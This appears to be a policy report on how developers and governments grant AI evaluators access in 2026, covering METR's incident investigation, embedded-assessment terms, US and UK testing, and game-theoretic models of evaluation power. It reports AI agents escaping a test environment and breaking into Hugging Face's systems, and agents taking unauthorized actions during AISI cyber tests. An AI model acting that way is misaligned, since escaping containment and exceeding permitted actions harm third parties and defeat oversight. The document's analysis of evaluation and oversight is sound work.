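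### Six days at OpenAI

METR had less access at OpenAI in July and August 2026, when it worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate an incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data.

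*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes other limits on the investigation. The researchers could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material to examine that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

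OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

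Readers can allow for a deletion more easily than for a change of emphasis. If an alarming finding is moved from the first page to the tenth, fewer readers will notice it, but the evaluator can still truthfully say that the developer removed nothing material.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. He said they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-like access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

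Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

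Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business. But if a contract treats nearly everything the evaluator learns on site as confidential, the clause gives the company something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

Evaluators have asked for minimum terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues note that the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible. In September, evaluators issued a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. In mid-October, METR published a proposal for private interviews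 with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access, according to Reuters.

Evaluators would have a stronger bargaining position if they shared minimum terms and all refused work that did not meet them. Otherwise, a developer could turn to whichever evaluator would accept less. An evaluator may still have good reasons to accept less at first, such as learning how a company works or earning its trust.

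### Proposed terms for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of terms. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. They would then not have to renegotiate each time they found something unexpected. At OpenAI, a rule like this might have got the missing transcripts to the investigators sooner, or at least obliged the company to explain the gaps.

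The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would describe the scope, findings, evidence and main uncertainties, along with any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would see the report before publication and could redact sensitive information within narrow limits. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions were material. A regular schedule would also help expose silent withdrawal, because readers would notice a missing report.

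Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to specify how the developer handles the findings. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish a plan saying which recommendations it would adopt, and then report on its progress. As the arrangements matured, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if these steps had failed.

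On-site evaluators are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could supervise them, keep them physically separate from unrelated operations, vet them, limit what they take off site, and require a cooling-off period before they work elsewhere. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators were discussing similar measures, including having lab employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

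These protections have drawbacks for the evaluation. Staff may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching, which is presumably one reason METR asked for private interviews. Cooling-off periods and bans on working at two labs would be hardest on small organizations, which may not have enough specialists for a separate team at each lab. These restrictions would also make it harder for one person to compare practices across labs.

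### What the companies agreed to in autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge.

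OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The table compares some of these arrangements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No approval needed; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
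| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

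METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is deeper access than API testing provides, but critics say it falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, that it limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the assessments checks whether it follows its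 own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor.

Terms can reasonably differ between evaluations, since a study of model internals needs different access from a review of test quality. The limits on scope and staff contact are more serious, because even an evaluator with full editorial control can publish only what its access allowed it to find. Readers cannot tell from a statement about redactions what the evaluator might have learned from employees it did not meet.

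### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute over what employees may tell evaluators began on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was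 the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about which information to share or how to send it, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to choose between the accounts.

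The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose may say less, and an evaluator can't tell an employee who knows nothing from one who is afraid to speak. Balesni later wrote that in the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

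UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This makes sharing the default, but encouragement may not reassure an employee who fears dismissal. An access agreement could also list the subjects that staff must not discuss and protect them from discipline for answering an evaluator's questions about anything else.

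## Government testers and the competition for first access

METR and Apollo can only ask for better terms or walk away. A government can also become a developer's customer, regulate it or restrict where it sells, so developers have more to lose by refusing a government.

### What governments bring to the bargain

In the US, classified knowledge of threats that is useful for testing is spread across many agencies, and CAISI brings some of it together. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which national security experts from different agencies give feedback on evaluations. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A private evaluator could copy those security precautions, but its staff still couldn't check a model's answers against intelligence they aren't allowed to read.

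Secure facilities should also make developers more willing to share sensitive versions of their models. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. These versions should avoid many of the refusals that limited SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5.

Contracts also give governments influence. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. A developer could still refuse the test, but it would lose those customers.

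### CAISI's agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research.

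CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Its announcement did not name those models, describe the findings or explain what the developers had changed as a result. The total shows that CAISI had regular access, but not how deep it was or how much difference the tests made.

The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website within days. A source told Axios that staff were ordered to take it down and given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record about the removal or whether the program was continuing.

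### Agreements that are hard to refuse

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model after a White House security directive. Officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models because they were unsafe for the public.

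Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied. In July, sources told CNBC that the government was also deciding which organizations could join the companies' early-access programs for cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

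The White House disputed that description. Quartz (2026) reports that an official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, that companies choose whether to engage with it, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

A developer can be legally free to refuse early government access and still think refusal too dangerous. Suppose granting access would lose it 4 units of value through delay and exposed secrets, and bring it feedback worth 1. With nothing else at stake, it would refuse, to avoid a net loss of 3. But if it thinks refusing would add a 10% chance of losing a product worth 50, the expected loss from refusing is 5, so it would agree. It would do so as long as it put that chance above 6%. Officials never need to mention the threat, because developers can remember what happened to Fable 5.

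This kind of pressure also changes what people can infer from a developer's agreement to testing. In the unravelling argument, a developer that volunteers shows some confidence in its model. But a developer that is afraid to refuse will agree whatever it expects the test to find, so its agreement reveals little. A refusal reveals more, because the developer must have had a strong reason to accept the risk of refusing.

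### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump had set out a more formal process on June 2, in Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create, among other things, a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

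The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two would choose together. The order bars using these provisions to require a license or government permission before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but said it created significant institutional structures, including a government-managed review window.

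The length of that window was apparently negotiated. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just above the 20 that Charnock and colleagues assume for their lowest access level. The government would therefore have time for more than a quick test if it got the full 30 days.

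The classified process covers only cyber abilities. The order does not provide for similar benchmarks on biological weapons or on whether a model might escape human control. It also gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role through the Commerce Department, although CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers.

Officials met the companies on August 4 to go over the framework. Three sources told Axios that the White House would not publish it and that only participating companies would learn the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among those present. It was unclear from outside whether the framework was finished, since Axios described it as recently completed while Fortune wrote that the companies had reviewed a current draft.

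TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the reviews apply only to closed models, whose developers control access to them. If so, the framework omits the models for which testing before release could matter most, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. With a closed model, the developer can still withdraw it or repair its safeguards, as OpenAI did after AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

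Companies can still reveal that they are taking part. Google said in autumn 2026 that it was working with the government's voluntary process for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had initially given only to selected cyber defenders (Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*). But people who don't know what the process requires can't tell how much that should reassure them.

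### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. The article is the first source cited in *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Budd described reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal article said only that CAISI's ability to share its findings publicly appeared to be in question. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies.

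Officials disagreed about the change. According to the Journal's sources, some believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His argument was mainly about competition with China. CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide whether to use those models. Budd also argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

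In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. (The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The move could give test results more influence over policy but would also put the testers under officials who had been asking companies to restrict their releases.

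Some work connected with CAISI still reached the public after the renaming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with CAISI and tested about 30 frontier models. The best models got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. These results are some evidence about safeguards in general, but they do not replace CAISI's findings from its own tests of unreleased models.

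### The request to test in America first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving AISI the pre-release access it had given for earlier models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI, and that the company had given similar American bodies access. Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. The Greek news site Enikos.gr also quotes Anthropic as saying it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

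That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap when writing to Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who leads the Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete noted that no organization outside the US had received Mythos 5.1. He also cited AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release as evidence that AISI still had access to some of the most capable models.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

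A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. In public, the British government said only that AISI was continuing to work closely with the US government and both companies. Other officials played down the effect on AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

It is unclear whether the request was a change in US policy, as Bloomberg described it, or the existing policy for every new model, as the American official described it. If the official was right, OpenAI either obtained American clearance before AISI tested GPT-6 Astra or disregarded the policy. It is also unclear how directly the request affected Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, which fits Anthropic's statement about coordinating with the government, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described what officials asked of it.

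The June 2 order may explain this. It lets the government see a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners". If officials counted AISI among those partners, the September request would apply the order's sequence to an allied government. The order does not mention allied governments, so this is only a guess.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US had reversed the request. Trump's spokespersons, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement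 would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, had launched 23 days before Politico's story, so at least 40 days passed between its release and the reversal.

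### AISI's access since October

Since then, AISI has tested at least one new OpenAI model before release. On December 1, it published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong defenses and no planted route for an attacker. Both models took over the protected research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)).

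AISI ran both models with their safeguards disabled, which would normally require OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its November launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reversal therefore made a practical difference in OpenAI's case, or at least did not come too late to make one. The December results cover no Anthropic models, so they don't show whether AISI has regained early access to the Mythos series.

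### One developer and several governments

The US and Britain both wanted to influence the same decision by the same companies, a situation economists call common agency. One party, the agent, makes a choice that matters to several others, called principals. Each principal can reward or punish the agent but cannot control what the other principals do. The agent weighs all the principals' offers and threats, and a principal with little to offer may get nothing when its wishes conflict with those of a stronger one.

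Suppose a test by AISI is worth 3 to a developer, because AISI finds flaws and lends the developer credibility. If the US asks the developer to wait, and the developer would lose 5 on average by ignoring the request, it will withhold the model. Even if AISI made its test 50% more valuable, raising its worth to 4.5, it still wouldn't get access. To get access with the original test, Britain would have to add a reward or penalty worth more than 2, perhaps through government contracts. If the US drops its request, the developer will share the model again without any British concession.

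The US government has more power over these developers than Britain does because they are American and it can restrict their exports. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that power. But if Britain passed such a law and the US prohibited what it required, a developer could not obey both governments.

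The White House asked only to test first, but a developer in a hurry may let it be the only tester before release. If the US takes 30 days and AISI then takes two weeks, the developer must wait 44 days to launch. If the developer loses more from the extra two weeks than the 3 it gains from AISI's test, it will launch on day 30, leaving AISI no time to test before release. Testing at the same time would avoid the extra two weeks.

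AISI's lost time doesn't harm the US, so the US has little reason to consider it when it sets the order. The problem would grow if other governments followed its example. Five governments that each wanted two weeks alone with a model would delay it by 70 days, even if each thought its own request modest. They could avoid this by testing in parallel or pooling their work, as CAISI and AISI have sometimes done.

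If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the US government may reasonably want to use it first, so that it can repair its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. But British systems often run the same software, so delaying British access to protect American networks could leave British ones exposed for longer. If the US shared the flaws it found, Britain could repair its systems without having the model.

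### What AISI's expertise was worth

AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, even though it is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, with an annual budget of about £66 million according to the Greek site Reporter.gr. Its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use its testing software, Inspect.

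AISI's expertise may still have helped to reverse the American request, because it gave the companies a reason to want AISI back and the US government a reason to think British tests would be useful. The public record doesn't show how much this mattered compared with Narayan's lobbying or the King's summit. But Britain got its access back by persuading the US government, which in the example above is the only approach that works for a tester whose work is worth less to the developer than American goodwill.

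AISI can also do useful work without early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. These are reasonable uses of AISI's staff, but the British testing firms would need access to American models too. Only the proposal on critical infrastructure would give Britain much new leverage, because developers that wanted to sell to infrastructure operators would have a reason to cooperate.

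Losing early access would probably hurt AISI's expertise over time, because testers who get each generation of models late will take longer to learn that their tests have become too easy. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test to remain difficult for months, for example, but the first new models it tried beat the test.

### What the public loses when results stay secret

The public can learn very different amounts from the three main government testing arrangements.

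| Testing arrangement | Basis for access | Main subject | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five developers | National security risks | Some earlier reports; uncertain since June 2026 |
| NSA-led process | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Cyber abilities | The order, but not the benchmarks or the framework |
| AISI | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Cyber abilities, safeguards and model behavior | Published results and their limitations |

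In response to AISI's December report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design of Zero Energy, told organizations to revisit their cyber risk assessments. It warned that any from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and advised disconnecting systems that didn't need to be online. If AISI had sent the results only to ministers, the centre could still have given this advice, but companies would have had less reason to act on it quickly.

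Publication also let outsiders see the test's weaknesses. AISI disclosed that the simulated company had no security staff responding to the attack, that one Windows protection was switched off, and that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. Readers can therefore conclude that the models have become much better at attacking networks, but not that they could break into any well-defended company. If a classified test contained the same router error, only people with clearance could notice it.

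In August, AISI also reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 122 runs of tasks that involved searching for software vulnerabilities, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Customers could use this finding to decide how closely to supervise the model. The classified American process might never produce such a finding, because the order requires agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities but not whether the models stay within their instructions.

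Secret testing can still make models safer. The order allows agencies to share classified assessments with developers and researchers, who can then fix a model before release. Secrecy also protects information about threats and keeps attackers from learning which methods worked. Those reasons justify withholding the details of a newly discovered way to attack a power grid.

They are much weaker reasons for withholding the name of the model, the length of the test or the general conclusion. Without those facts, the public can't distinguish a model that passed from one that failed or was never tested. If the government blocked every model that failed, people could infer from a release that the model had passed. But under the order the government cannot require companies to get permission before a release, and the White House insists that companies decide when to release their models, so a launch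 after a secret test is only weak evidence of safety.

Selective publication could mislead people further. The US government wants to know about dangerous models, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. If CAISI published flaws in DeepSeek's models and kept similar flaws in American models secret, buyers would think the American models were safer than they were, even if every published finding was correct. CAISI has published results for an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested with AISI in 2024. If it always published the same basic facts about every model it tests, readers could see whether it was treating both countries' companies alike.

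## Whether contributing to a joint evaluation gives influence over its conclusions

Evaluators sometimes test a model together, as CAISI and AISI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Each party brings something the others need and may expect a say in the findings in return. Game theory offers a way to measure each party's contribution, but a large contribution doesn't guarantee any control over the report.

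### Dividing the gain from working together

In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a gain that several parties produce together. If the parties join one at a time, each gets credit for what its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose an evaluation is worth 1 and needs the developer and at least one of two evaluators, A and B. The three join one at a time, and the credit goes to the one whose arrival first makes the evaluation possible.

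| Order of arrival | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A |
| Developer, B, A | B |
| A, developer, B | Developer |
| B, developer, A | Developer |
| A, B, developer | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer |

The developer gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3 and each evaluator's is 1/6. If the two evaluators act as one, only two parties remain and each arrives last half the time, so the evaluators' combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Adding more competing evaluators lowers their combined share. With four interchangeable evaluators, the developer would get 4/5 and each evaluator 1/20.

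Acting as one helps the evaluators only because the developer could replace either with the other. If the evaluation needed both, perhaps because one had classified knowledge and the other had expertise in biology, each of the three parties would get 1/3. The evaluators would lose by acting as one, since their combined share would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

These shares measure value, which an evaluator can receive as early access, staff training or public credit without gaining any control over the report's text. To measure control, we can repeat the calculation, counting whose approval the report needs instead of who contributed to the evaluation. If it needs only the developer's approval, the developer has all the control and the evaluators have none, even though the evaluation could not happen without them. In METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, the companies supplied the models but could not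 block the public report.

### Choosing the test

A party can also shape a conclusion by choosing the test, even if it writes none of the conclusion itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much influence this can give, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full results to a judge. Their numbers apply equally well to an AI model that needs approval.

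Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being safe, and a decision maker will approve it if that chance is at least 50%. With no test, the decision maker refuses. A perfect test would lead to approval 30% of the time. But a designer who wants approval can do better with a test that passes every safe model and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. For 100 such models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
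|---|---|---|
| 30 safe models | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unsafe models | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, which is just enough for the decision maker to approve them. The designer therefore gets approval for 60% of the models, although everyone knows that only 30% are safe. Nobody has lied, and the decision maker knows exactly how the test works.

The test does not help the decision maker make more right decisions. Without it, the decision maker could refuse all 100 models and be right about 70. With the test, the decision maker is right about the 40 models that fail and 30 of the 60 that pass, which is also 70.

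The designer needs no private information to do this. In the model, the designer and the decision maker start with the same 30% estimate, and the designer's advantage comes only from choosing the test. A developer that chose the test would therefore keep this advantage even if evaluators knew everything it knew.

A decision maker that can commit to a stricter standard does better. If it required a 75% chance of safety, the designer could let only 10 unsafe models pass alongside the 30 safe ones. The approval rate would fall to 40%, and the decision maker would be right 90 times out of 100.

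Real designers have less control over their tests than the designer in the example, since nobody knows how to build a test that passes exactly three-sevenths of unsafe models. But the example understates their power in other ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer cannot hide or distort a result, while developers can often redact one. They also assume that the decision maker knows how the test was designed. If the decision maker trusted any pass without asking about the test, a designer could get every model approved by using a test that none could fail.

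An outsider that only supplies questions for such a test may not change the outcome much. If the designer can adjust the pass mark after seeing the questions, it can keep the approval rate near 60% no matter who wrote them.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power in evaluation projects. Design authority covers what to test and how to score and interpret the results, while infrastructure authority is control over the models, computing power, data and funding. The paper further divides design authority into framework authority, which is the power to set rules such as what counts as harm, and content authority, which is the power to supply tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. An outsider with content authority might supply the test questions but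 have no say in the pass mark.

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power means the two kinds of authority. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use the infrastructure, and adequacy covers whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits its setting. Independence is the evaluator's ability to choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

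The researchers first applied the framework to AI evaluation in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 sources in detail and selected 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Configuration | Who held authority | African projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
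| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African teams led the design but did not control infrastructure | 5 | Partial in the three that ran models |
| Constrained independence | African teams led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |
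| Execution without design | An organization ran tests that others had designed | 0 | Appears only in the international tests |

The two highly independent projects were small. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors. A team at South African universities used the universities' own computers and some paid cloud services to build SAfriSenti, a collection of tweets for testing whether models can recognize sentiment. By contrast, the African research community Masakhane designed the Uhura benchmark but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of its employees were co-authors. Masakhane published its findings independently, but either company could have ended its access.

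No project that had only design authority achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

In one study of ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans to researchers in Barcelona, who designed the evaluation and did all the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images. Because the analysis needed so little computing power, free cloud credits would not have given the hospitals any influence over the findings. For that, they would have needed a role in the design and people with the time and training to fill it.

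### Three international joint tests

Adan and colleagues also examined joint tests by an international network of government institutes to find out whether this pattern was specific to Africa. The network began in November 2024, has ten members, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in late 2025.

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages as well as cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all because the US did not take part in the third. Singapore and the UK had a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other institutes in two.

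| Institutes | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises they led or designed new parts of | Exercises they led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the US | One | One | One |
| Australia | Two | Two | None |
| France | One | Two | None |
| South Korea | One | One | None |
| EU AI Office | One | None | None |
| Kenya | None | One | None |
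| Canada | None | None | None |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a member that ran tests without designing them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it designing any. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running models. Because Canada is a rich country, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income cannot fully explain the division of work.

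### Kenya's changing role

Kenya's part in the design grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff checked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools the tasks required. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of all the tasks, and Kenya's ten made up about one in eight of the 79 on fraud. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, wrote the guides for the people checking the results and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained authority over content but, as far as the record shows, not over infrastructure.

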